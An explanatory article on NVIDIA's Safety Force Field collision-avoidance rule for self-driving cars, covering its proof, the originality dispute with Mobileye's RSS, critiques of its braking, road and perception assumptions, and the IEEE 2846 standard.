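# David Nistér's Safety Force Field and the debate over provable safety for self-driving cars

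## What does the Safety Force Field prove?

The Safety Force Field (SFF) is a rule for avoiding collisions between road users. The chipmaker NVIDIA published it with a mathematical proof in March 2019 as a safeguard for self-driving cars. Many of these cars use a learned driving system, in which neural networks trained on data handle perception or decisions. Nobody can read through such a network and confirm that it will always brake in time. SFF leaves the driving software unchanged and adds a supervisor, a simpler, separate layer that checks each command and overrides unsafe ones. Control engineers call such a layer a safety filter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain in *The Safety Filter* that engineers can design one without knowing what task the main software performs, so that software can keep learning and changing.

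David Nistér, a computer vision researcher, led the work. He had joined Tesla in 2015 and, according to Electrek (2017), was its head of computer vision. The Information reported that he moved to NVIDIA to develop software for high-definition maps, and Calcalist's *With New Hire, Nvidia Targets Mobileye, Report Says* dates the move to April 2017. By the time SFF launched, he was vice president of autonomous driving software. In the NVIDIA (2019) press release, he compared cars using SFF to magnets that repel each other.

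### The rule

SFF starts from the safety procedure, the manoeuvre that brings a road user to a stop. For a car, this usually means braking firmly while holding the lane. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) requires every road user to begin its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. The rest of the theory defines "too late" and "at least as good" precisely.

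*Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a patent application by the same four engineers, sets out the equations. It defines a car's state as its position, direction and speed. In the simplest safety procedure, the car keeps its direction fixed and brakes at any rate between two limits. The minimum braking profile is the gentlest braking that still counts as carrying out the procedure, and the maximum braking profile is the hardest braking physically possible. SFF needs both because an oncoming driver has to know how far the car might still travel, while the driver behind has to know how abruptly it might stop.

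The car's claimed set is all the space and time that the car, plus a margin around it, could occupy during any stop between those limits. A fast car's claimed set extends far ahead of it, while a wall's is its own footprint for all time. The critical moment is when two claimed sets are about to touch.

Suppose two cars approach head-on at 20 m/s (72 km/h), each with a minimum braking rate of 5 m/s². A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so each needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 m. Ignoring reaction time, their claimed sets touch when the cars are 80 m apart. SFF does not constrain either driver until then. Both must then brake, and if they do, they stop just short of each other.

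A following car is a different case. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the leader may brake as hard as 8 m/s² while the follower commits to only 5 m/s². The leader could stop within 39.1 m and the follower needs 62.5 m, so the follower must keep a gap of at least 23.4 m. The leader's only obligation is to brake no harder than the maximum profile, since nobody can reasonably forbid a driver to brake.

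The safety potential measures how badly two road users' claimed sets overlap. It is a function of their states that is positive where the sets overlap and zero elsewhere, apart from a thin margin that lets it rise just before contact. Nistér and colleagues suggest one version that runs both safety procedures forward to the first moment of contact and adds up how much longer each car would have kept moving. If the two oncoming cars start braking only when they are 60 m apart, they meet after 2 seconds, each still doing 10 m/s with 2 seconds of braking left, so the potential is 4 seconds. Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures of traffic danger, classes the scale as ordinal, meaning that a situation that scores 4 is worse than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

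Whenever a conflict is imminent, the Safety Force Field requires each road user to do at least as much to improve the safety potential as its safety procedure would.

This wording frees a leading car from the duty to brake without a special exception for leaders. Braking would make matters worse for the car behind, so almost anything the leader does is at least as good as its safety procedure. In a close cut-in, the car cutting in should swerve back but need not brake, because speeding up also opens the gap. The car behind it may brake or steer away. To find the permitted actions, the software calculates how small changes in steering and acceleration would alter the potential. According to Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, a post on NVIDIA's engineering blog, SFF then picks the permitted combination that least changes the command from the main driving software.

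### The proof

First, suppose a car brakes within its two limits for half a second and then recalculates its claimed set. Every stop now open to it was already open before, so the new set lies inside the old one. Two cars that begin their safety procedures with separate claimed sets therefore keep them separate until both have stopped. Each car's body always lies inside its own claimed set, so the cars cannot touch.

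That covers drivers who carry out the procedure itself. For drivers who do something else that is "at least as good", the proof turns to calculus. Write ρ for the safety potential, x for the ego vehicle's state (the ego vehicle being the one under analysis) and y for the other road user's state. By the chain rule,

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x)·(dx/dt) + (∂ρ/∂y)·(dy/dt)

The left-hand term depends on the ego vehicle's steering and braking, and the right-hand term on the other road user's. If each safety procedure contributes zero or less to ρ, and each road user does at least as well as its procedure, then neither term is positive and ρ cannot rise. Since ρ can never be negative, it must stay at zero if it starts there, so the claimed sets never overlap. This argument is attractive because the ego vehicle need not predict what the other driver will do. In a game with turns, a player has to search a tree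 of moves and replies, whereas here each road user only has to keep its own term from being positive.

With many road users, the ego vehicle faces one such condition for each of them, but together the conditions can't rule out every action. Each one compares the ego vehicle's action with its own safety procedure, and the procedure is always at least as good as itself, so following it satisfies every condition at once. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a car with others pushing in from both sides. A swerve that would help against one neighbour is now worse with respect to the other, so the remaining option is to brake hard and follow the road. They also warn against relying on cleverer evasive manoeuvres, which could put the car in somebody else's path.

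### Two guarantees

Two guarantees follow from this. The ego-only guarantee is that a vehicle obeying SFF does not add to the danger, whatever other people do. The no-collision guarantee is much stronger: according to Ng, no collisions can occur if all road users comply and perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins.

On a public road, only the ego-only guarantee applies, because other drivers have not agreed to follow any such rule. NVIDIA's sample program for developers likewise corrects only the ego vehicle's commands. No rule for one car could guarantee more. As Nistér and colleagues point out, a car with traffic on all sides has nowhere to go if the car ahead brakes and the car behind speeds up.

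The two promises also need slightly different mathematics. In the patent application, Nistér and colleagues first require only that the potential not rise when both road users carry out their safety procedures, which is enough for the no-collision proof. The ego-only guarantee needs a stricter condition, which the application presents as an option, that each procedure taken alone must contribute zero or less to the change in the potential. The simple sum of remaining braking times can fail this condition. For example, two oncoming cars travelling at 30 and 10 m/s, 35 m apart and both braking at 5 m/s², would meet after 1 second, with 5 and 1 seconds of braking left. The chain-rule terms are then +2/3 for the faster car and −2/3 for the slower one. Their total is zero, as the no-collision proof requires, but the faster car counts as adding to the danger even though it follows its safety procedure.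 Engineers who want the ego-only guarantee in this form must therefore choose a potential that meets the stricter condition.

The no-collision proof also assumes that everyone starts out clear of conflict. The two cars that began braking at 60 m obey the rule from that moment on but still crash, because their braking holds the potential at 4 seconds without reducing it.

SFF also has to allow extra distance for reaction time and sensor error, and it can only act on what it takes as input. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow* describes a version that considers obstacles within 120 m of the car. If two oncoming cars are each traveling faster than about 88 km/h and brake at 5 m/s², they would have to start braking when they are more than 120 m apart to avoid colliding.

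Neither guarantee covers traffic law. A car can drive into a junction, stop there and block everyone while fully obeying SFF, because SFF always allows a car to stand still. NVIDIA deliberately put yielding in a separate layer of software so that basic collision avoidance would not depend on reading a traffic light correctly.

### The dispute with Mobileye

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published a similar model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), before SFF, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel owned at the time of the dispute. RSS defines safe distances ahead of the car and to its sides, and prescribes a "proper response" when traffic breaches them. Later researchers formalized the scheme. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous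 Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an RSS rule for a particular traffic scenario as a condition on the traffic paired with a proper response that provably preserves that condition. RSS also has its own no-collision theorem, which *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) states as the lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules.

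On 25 March 2019, a week after NVIDIA launched SFF, Mobileye accused it of imitation in *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019). Baumer (2019), in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, attributes the post to Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the three inventors of RSS. Shashua called SFF a "close replica" and matched its terms to those of RSS: "safety procedure" for "proper response", "unsafe situation" for "dangerous situation", and "critical moment" for "danger threshold". He added that NVIDIA had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety, then backed out.

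Shashua also objected on technical grounds. He argued that no one can implement a safety model without knowing exactly what response it requires, and said he could find no safety procedure in NVIDIA's paper beyond one simple example, which he thought would make for useless driving. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. Baumer quotes him as calling Shashua "a great man, but he is wrong in this matter". Huang said the two companies shared a goal and both used mathematics to reach it, but their methods differed.

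The Safety Force Field resembles Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Both have a trigger, a prescribed response and a theorem about what happens when everyone complies, and both papers use a picture of a boxed-in car to show that absolute safety is impossible. NVIDIA's introduction also endorses the maxim "Right of way is given, not taken", which is one of Mobileye's five common-sense rules, but its only reference is to NVIDIA's own technical paper.

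Huang's point about method holds up best on steering. Shashua paired RSS's safe lateral distance with SFF "in higher dimensions", but SFF has no separate lateral distance. It checks whether whole volumes of space and time overlap, so it treats braking and steering together. Nistér and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that noses diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. The car is clear of the vehicle behind it neither lengthwise nor sideways, so a model that measures the two distances separately and insists that at least one be safe has to forbid the move. SFF permits it as long as both vehicles could still stop in time. That is a gain in permissiveness, the freedom to drive without breaking the safety rules, and it comes at the price of heavier computation, which Ng acknowledges. (NVIDIA, as it happens, sells the processors.)

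The complaint about the missing safety procedure was half right. The introduction describes several ways to handle the steering, including going straight on, staying on the current steering circle and following the lane, but it gives no braking rates. The patent application, published that August, supplies formulas and some illustrative figures, such as a car at 60 mph that stops within three seconds under one braking profile and four under another. Those work out at about 8.9 and 6.7 m/s². Documentation for a later version of DriveWorks, NVIDIA's software kit for developers, is more definite about steering. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* lists three procedures:

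- freeze the steering angle and come to a stop, which is the default;
- continue straight ahead and come to a stop;
- line up with the road and come to a stop.

Developers can also make the claimed sets widen over time to allow for uncertainty and reaction time, except with the straight-ahead option. The page lists no braking rate among its settings, so an outsider could learn which way an SFF car would steer in an emergency but not how hard NVIDIA expected it to brake.

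Mobileye made RSS public in August 2017. NVIDIA's introduction dates its technical paper to 2017 as well, without giving a month. The earliest firm date for SFF is 2 February 2018, when NVIDIA filed the first of the provisional applications behind its patent application. Mobileye therefore has the better claim to have published first, and Huang's launch-day description of SFF as "first-of-its-kind", which Shashua quoted back at him, was hard to defend. The dates don't establish whether anyone copied anything. About five months passed between the publication of RSS and that filing, which is long enough to borrow an idea, but the two teams could also have been working on the same problem at once.

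### An outside implementation

Few people outside NVIDIA have been able to test SFF, since the company released its code only to approved users. Suk, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University in South Korea wrote their own version and ran it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, 2022).

They changed the design considerably. They trained a neural network to predict claimed sets from the vehicles' states and a bird's-eye map, instead of computing the sets from a fixed safety procedure. They also dropped the supervisor and let the safety potential control the accelerator and brake at all times, while a separate controller steers along an imaginary centre line. They wanted smoother driving, without a "panic button" that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard.

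The test took place in a small simulated town with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles. At higher levels of "aggression", those vehicles more often ignored traffic lights or changed lanes without regard to their surroundings. Suk and colleagues ran each driving policy 50 times at each level, for up to 5,000 time steps per run, and ended a run as soon as the car was in a collision. They measured how many destinations the car reached and how long it went without an accident. The table gives their averages for the SFF-based policy, an RSS implementation and CARLA's built-in autopilot.

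| Aggression of other vehicles | Arrivals: SFF | Arrivals: RSS | Arrivals: autopilot | Accident-free steps: SFF | Accident-free steps: RSS | Accident-free steps: autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 2,495 | 2,115 | 1,690 |
| Low | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2,287 | 2,427 | 1,506 |
| Intermediate | 1.24 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 2,050 | 2,173 | 1,436 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1,886 | 2,594 | 1,332 |

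The SFF-based car reached the most destinations at every level of recklessness among the other vehicles, by a wide margin over RSS. It was safer than RSS only when the other vehicles drove carefully. As they grew more reckless, its accident-free time fell steadily, and at the highest level the RSS car went more than a third longer without an accident. Part of that difference may be because the RSS car made less progress, which left it less exposed to accidents. Suk and colleagues report only averages, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

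An average of 2,495 steps out of a possible 5,000 also means that at least half of the SFF-based car's runs ended in a collision, even with no aggression. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, because a network's estimate of a claimed set has none of the properties the proof relies on. An estimated set can grow while a car brakes, and the design does not require the car to do at least as well as a fixed safety procedure.

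## Does the proof hold with real brakes, real roads and imperfect perception?

SFF's guarantees depend on how hard each car can brake, how quickly it reacts, and where everything around it is. In *Safety Forcefield Verification*, a poster from an internship at NVIDIA, Vorbach called SFF provably safe under some assumptions but added that its "real-world robustness must be quantified".

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these numbers for RSS, Mobileye's rival model, in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. Weast was at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and funded the research. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the findings, which include a type of crash that RSS's formula misses and a long list of ways real roads can break its assumptions. The paper does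 not discuss SFF, so its findings apply to SFF only where the two models depend on the same things.

### The following-distance formula

RSS sets a minimum gap between a car and the one ahead. In the worst case it allows for, the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still speeding up. After a short response time the follower brakes too, but only at the weakest rate its brakes guarantee. The gap must be at least

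d = u·t + ½·a·t² + (u + a·t)² / 2b − v² / 2c

Here u is the follower's speed, v is the leader's speed and t is the response time. The follower's maximum acceleration is a, its weakest braking is b, and the leader's hardest braking is c. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

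Koopman and colleagues confirmed the formula for common situations, but their modelling also revealed crashes that it misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the following car has much better brakes, it can hit the leading car while braking, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leading car's.

Suppose a sports car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest it can. The sports car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of about 21 m. But the sports car gains 23.5 m on the lorry before their speeds match, three seconds after it starts to brake. If it started 21 m behind, it hits the lorry at a relative speed of about 4 m/s. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula by also calculating the gap needed at the moment of equal speed and using the larger of the two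 distances.

SFF does not have this fault, because a collision halfway through braking shows up as an overlap of claimed sets. The paper's other findings are a much bigger problem for SFF.

### Brakes and roads

Both models need a lower limit on the ego vehicle's braking and an upper limit on the braking of the car ahead, and neither limit is easy to determine.

Most cars cannot brake harder than 1g (9.81 m/s², the acceleration of gravity), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this is true of every vehicle a self-driving car might follow. Owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres, and a driver's leg strength also affects braking. Manufacturers could cap braking force, but too strict a cap would lengthen stops and cause other crashes. Overheated or wet brakes and worn tyres can also leave the self-driving car itself with less braking than its software calculates.

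Small errors in the assumed braking limits can make the following gap too short. With the limits in NVIDIA's patent application, an SFF car brakes at 6.7 m/s² and the car ahead at no more than 8.9 m/s². If both are travelling at 25 m/s, the SFF car would need a gap of 11.5 m, plus an allowance for reaction time. If the car ahead can brake at 1.1g (10.8 m/s²), the gap would need to be 17.7 m, plus the same allowance.

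The road matters even more. On a flat surface, tyres can slow a car at no more than μ times g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. On a downhill slope, gravity cancels part of that. If μ is 0.06, as it might be on ice, a car cannot stop at all on a downhill gradient steeper than 6%, so no following distance is long enough. Bends also use up grip. A car cornering at 0.5g on a road where μ is 0.8 has only about 0.62g left for braking. This affects SFF directly because its usual safety procedure is to brake firmly while the car stays in its lane.

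Average road conditions are a poor guide to how well a car can brake, because braking depends on the strip of road under each tyre during the stop. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes hard on a track cleared through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

They illustrate the effect on following distance with two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 0.3g. Under those conditions, the original RSS formula gives these gaps:

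| Follower's weakest braking | Leader's hardest braking | Required gap | Gap in seconds of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 0.8g | 33 m | 1.3 |
| 0.6g | 1.0g | 41 m | 1.6 |
| 0.3g | 1.0g | 100 m | 4.0 |
| 0.06g (ice) | 1.0g | 576 m | 23 |

A car already on ice could not accelerate at 0.3g, but lowering that figure to 0.06g only reduces the last gap to 524 m.

Worst-case proof conflicts with permissiveness. To be guaranteed safe in all weathers, a car has to keep the gap in the bottom row all year. If every driver did so, a motorway lane would carry about 155 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,400 at the gap in the top row. People would want to use a car designed around the top row, but its guarantee would no longer hold once the road froze.

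SFF faces the same choice. Its proof relies on a car's claimed set never growing while the car carries out its safety procedure, and ice can break that assumption. Suppose a car at 25 m/s starts to brake at 5 m/s². After one second it is doing 20 m/s and needs another 40 m to stop. If it then reaches ice and can brake at only 0.06g, it needs about 340 m. Its claimed set has grown and may now overlap with those of cars that were well clear a moment earlier, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

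The 120 m range of NVIDIA's sample version of SFF is also a limit, because a car travelling faster than about 43 km/h on ice like this cannot stop within that distance.

### Dividing the operational design domain

Koopman and colleagues rejected feeding probability distributions through the RSS equations because that would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also rejected picking "worst-case" limits that hold only most of the time, which, they wrote, "simply buries the problem".

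They propose splitting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, into many small regions called micro-ODDs. Each region has its own limits on things like slope and grip. Designers work out the worst case within those limits and prove that the car is safe there. Engineers can also reproduce that worst case on a test track. A region can be very narrow where driving is common, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. Regions for rarer conditions can be broader. On a hill with patches of ice, for instance, the car should be cautious whatever the exact slope. Defensive regions cover conditions outside the ODD, where the car usually tries to come to a stop.

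The car then has to work out which region it is in. Koopman and colleagues suggest a Bayesian approach, in which the software combines what its sensors detect with prior expectations. When the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, it should switch to a region that allows for ice even if no sensor has detected any. When a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down in case a child follows. The paper leaves the mathematics of these switches for later work.

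This is an improvement because the car can keep a 33 m gap on a dry road, and the proof's stated scope no longer includes conditions it doesn't cover. Engineers also have a single rate to measure, which is how often the car chooses the wrong region.

But all the uncertainty is now in that choice, which depends on sensors, maps and forecasts, and nobody can prove it correct. Koopman and colleagues point out that a weather service becomes safety-critical once a car relies on it.

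The boundaries between regions also cause problems. A car following at 33 m cannot open a 576 m gap the moment it reaches ice, so it enters the new region too close for a proof that assumes a safe starting gap to apply. The no-collision proof for SFF has the same weakness. To keep the guarantee, the car has to open the gap before it reaches the boundary, so a dry road that might soon turn icy needs some of the caution of an icy one. Where ice is hard to predict, this caution removes much of the permissiveness gained by dividing up the ODD.

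### Checking the model on the road

A car can also run a small program, called a run-time monitor, that checks whether events still fit the model that engineers proved safe. ModelPlex is a method for building such monitors.

Researchers wrote RSS's rules for cars in a single lane as a mathematical model that combines driving decisions with equations of motion. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the rules never collide. They also proved that RSS's safe distance is as short as it can be, since any smaller gap allows a crash.

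ModelPlex turns such a model into a test on two successive sets of measurements. For one car following another, the test passes in two situations:

- the gap is at least the safe distance, and both cars' accelerations are within their limits;
- the gap is no more than the safe distance, the follower is braking at least as hard as its minimum (or has stopped), and the leader is braking no harder than its maximum.

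The monitor raises an alarm at anything else. The difficult reasoning is done in advance, so the car's computer only has to do some arithmetic. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have started to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the crash.

A monitor like this works best against faulty software, because the car can switch to a response that engineers have already proved safe. It is weaker against a faulty assumption about the road. It can detect that the car is slowing at 0.6 m/s² instead of the model's minimum of 5, but only after braking has begun, when the gap may already be too short. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car might test its brakes occasionally to find out how quickly it can slow down.

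The monitor also takes its measurements from the car's own sensors. If those sensors miss the vehicle ahead, the monitor has no measurements to compare and gives no warning.

### Perception

Nistér and colleagues treat measurement uncertainty separately from outright errors. To handle uncertainty, SFF puts a confidence interval around each measurement and calculates with the least favourable end. If the car ahead is measured at 25 m/s, give or take 1 m/s, SFF uses 24 m/s. With braking at 8 m/s², this shortens that car's calculated stopping distance from 39 to 36 m, so the car behind has to stay 3 m further back.

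Koopman and colleagues object to limits that hold only most of the time, and a confidence interval is one of these. If an interval is right 99.9% of the time and the car takes ten independent measurements a second, the true value falls outside it about once every 100 seconds. Few of those lapses would matter on the road, but the theorem doesn't cover any of them. Wider intervals would make lapses rarer, but they would also lengthen every gap the car keeps.

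Perception errors include missed objects, false detections and misclassified objects. Nistér and colleagues rely on redundancy to handle them. SFF works out the permitted actions separately for each of three perception systems, then allows any action permitted under at least two of them. If one system misses a pedestrian or detects an obstacle that isn't there, the other two outvote it.

How much this helps depends on whether the systems fail independently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each system misses 1 object in 1,000. The vote fails when at least two systems miss the same object. If their misses are independent, that happens about 3 times in a million. If all three systems share a tenth of their misses, the vote fails about 1 time in 10,000, roughly 34 times as often. Improving the systems separately would then hardly help, because the shared misses alone would still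 make the vote fail 1 time in 10,000.

Learned perception systems can miss the same objects if they share training data. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman explains that such systems may mishandle anything their training data lacked. Koopman's team once found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. Three networks trained on the same data could all have the same problem. Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If so, SFF's confidence intervals could be too narrow just when they need to be wide.

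Different kinds of sensor should help, since the colour of a raincoat doesn't affect radar. But the systems must also process their sensor data separately. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that ran into the back of a long, articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software followed only the front half. That tracker would have made the same mistake with three sets of sensors feeding it.

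Better training data will fix some of these failures. Koopman doubts that it can fix enough of them soon, because a vast number of rare situations together pose a serious risk. Robotaxi companies already fall back on remote human assistants in such cases, but this works only if the car detects that it needs help.

### Is avoiding collisions enough?

Even with perfect brakes and perception, a car obeying SFF could still block a junction. According to Koopman and Widen, the San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Some had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which lowered their own risk of a crash but held up emergency vehicles. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents injured anyone.

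Under ISO 26262, a widely used car-industry standard, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm means injury to people. Koopman and Widen (a law professor at the University of Miami) want a wider definition that counts any adverse outcome as a loss, including property damage and broader negative effects on society. Under their definition, an acceptably safe vehicle must satisfy a set of constraints that reflect the concerns of everyone affected. One constraint is low crash risk, and another might require a car to leave the travel lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the car's software detects no risk of a collision.

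SFF can supply only part of the case that a car is safe, and its designers never intended it to do more. A narrow supervisor is sensible as long as nobody thinks its guarantee covers the whole car.

In another 2026 essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman applies the wider definition to the industry's claim that its cars save lives. He imagines that self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that safe, despite the fall in deaths.

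Koopman also thinks a car should be judged by whether it did everything reasonable to avoid a crash, not by whether it was to blame. SFF partly meets this standard. It requires the car to brake for a pedestrian who steps out against the lights, but not to slow down beforehand because the pavement is crowded.

The crash-rate evidence for robotaxis is strong. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million earlier miles and puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. These figures describe a whole service rather than the effect of any one safety rule, and Koopman notes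 that no company has yet driven far enough to establish its rate of fatal crashes.

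## What may a car assume about other road users, and who decides?

The boxed-in car in NVIDIA's introduction to SFF has no protection if the vehicles around it close in. Engineers could require the car to have stopped before another vehicle reached it, but Nistér and colleagues point out that it could then never travel at speed in heavy traffic. Any car that does so relies on the assumption that other vehicles won't behave as dangerously as they could.

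SFF assumes that other drivers' braking will fall between two limits. Pedestrians need a different assumption, because they don't keep to lanes and can turn without warning.

### Pedestrians, seen and unseen

SFF gives each kind of road user its own safety procedure. For a pedestrian who isn't paying attention, the procedure can be to run in any direction as fast as possible. The claimed set is then a circle that widens at the pedestrian's top speed. Whichever way the pedestrian runs, the area they could reach by any given moment can only shrink, so the claimed set never grows and the proof still works. The car has to be able to stop before the circle reaches it, so the protection depends entirely on the limit on running speed.

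NVIDIA adds a separate check, called Last Safe Arrival, for areas that call for extra caution. It does not assume that pedestrians notice the car before it is in their path. To account for people the car cannot see, the software places imaginary road users at blind corners and behind parked cars, wherever real ones could reasonably be, and assumes they move within "reasonable velocity limits". The car then slows down or moves over. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that NVIDIA's introduction does not disclose the assumptions behind this.

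The choice of limit matters a great deal. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, collected measurements of how people move in its *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). One study in the review found that jaywalkers at junctions averaged 1.8 m/s and reached a top speed of 4.6 m/s.

A car at 50 km/h that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time a pedestrian covers about 4.5 m at 1.8 m/s, or 11.4 m at 4.6 m/s. If the car assumes pedestrians move no faster than 1.8 m/s, it can ignore anyone more than 4.5 m from its path, but with a limit of 4.6 m/s it may have to allow for people on the far side of the street. IEEE's summary also includes a figure of 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. A pedestrian that fast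 would cover 31 m while the car was stopping.

Most people on a pavement are much closer than that. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path, and the car must be able to stop before they could step into it. At 1.8 m/s, they would reach the path in 1.1 seconds, so the car could drive at up to about 15 km/h. At 4.6 m/s, they would reach it in 0.43 seconds, which is less than the car's response time, so the car could not meet the condition at any speed.

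Graubohm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, worked out the equivalent limit for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. If a person could step out at a distance s ahead, the car's speed must stay below

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

where a is its braking rate and t its reaction time. The limit applies only while the person could still get in front of the car before it passes. As moderate assumptions, they chose a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². At 5 m from the danger point, that allows 14 km/h.

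They then simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forces the car to pass three parked motorhomes with 0.325 m to spare. The extreme assumptions in the table combine a very slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who sprint into the road.

| Assumptions about hidden people | Lowest calculated speed limit | Average speed beside the motorhomes | Time for the whole route |
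|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance made | none | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even the moderate assumptions slow the car to below walking pace at each motorhome, and they still leave out running children and anyone who climbs out of a parked vehicle. Careful human drivers slow down much less. German law lets them trust adults on the pavement, but not children, to behave sensibly.

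A self-driving car that keeps up with ordinary traffic on such a street will therefore hit some of the people who step out. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which of these collisions are acceptable, because one company's choice determines how a whole fleet drives. They want a public debate and suggest that cities could redesign streets so that nobody can step out from behind parked vehicles.

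### From a formal model to a list of assumptions

The standard IEEE 2846 is the industry's main joint attempt to settle such questions. It began as a more ambitious project. In *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), Intel announced that a group led by its engineer Jack Weast would produce a rules-based mathematical model of driving decisions and a method for testing cars against it. Intel offered RSS as the starting point, and Mobileye described the project as part of RSS's advance into international standards.

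NVIDIA took part despite having a rival model, and Mobileye named it among the group's early members. Riccardo Mariani, who was NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety and also held a post in IEEE's Computer Society, endorsed the project in Intel's announcement. According to IEEE's *July - December 2020 Status Report* (2021), the group reviewed several formal models, including RSS, SFF and Rulebooks, which ranks driving rules by priority.

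By then the project's title had changed from "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations" to "Assumptions for Models". The group would now list what any model has to assume about other road users, rather than propose one model for everybody. This let companies with competing models agree. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about 30 organisations took part, with one vote each. Weast told the outlet, "We had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety", since a perfectly safe car would drive at 5 mph or not move at all.

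IEEE (2022) gives the publication date as 22 April 2022. Weast stepped down soon afterwards, and IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) names Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. Kevin Gay of Uber was chair by January 2023, according to IEEE (2023), and Favaro was back as interim chair in IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). That report lists eight active voting members, including NVIDIA but not Intel or Mobileye, which started the project.

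It is less clear whether SFF appears in the white paper that IEEE (2023) published to show how formal models can use the standard. IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024) gives the number of models as three, but IEEE doesn't name them there or in the paper's abstract. SFF could plausibly be one of them, since the 2020 review included it.

### What the standard requires

IEEE 2846 covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The group took common driving situations and, for each kind of road user in them, identified the properties of movement, such as speed, braking and direction, that could lead to a conflict with the ego vehicle. A safety model must assume a limit for each of these properties. The table shows some of IEEE's example limits.

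| Situation | Limits the model must assume |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Their hardest braking |
| Driving with another road user behind | Their strongest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time |
| Driving next to another road user | Their highest sideways speed and acceleration, and longest response time |
| A pedestrian crossing the road | Their highest speed, fastest change of direction and longest response time |
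| A junction with hidden road users | Their strongest acceleration, forwards and sideways, hardest braking and fastest change of direction |

The standard states these limits as symbols. For a car ahead, it requires the model to assume a maximum braking rate, β(t) ≤ β_max, but IEEE does not specify the value of β_max. In *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview by IEEE's standards arm, Weast said that government regulators should choose the values, as they already do for speed limits.

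A car could therefore satisfy the standard with an assumed pedestrian speed of 1.8 m/s or 4.6 m/s, provided its maker could defend the figure as reasonably foreseeable. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" gives little help in choosing between them, because whether a rate of occurrence is "measurable" depends on how long somebody measures, and almost anything a human body can do will eventually be observed.

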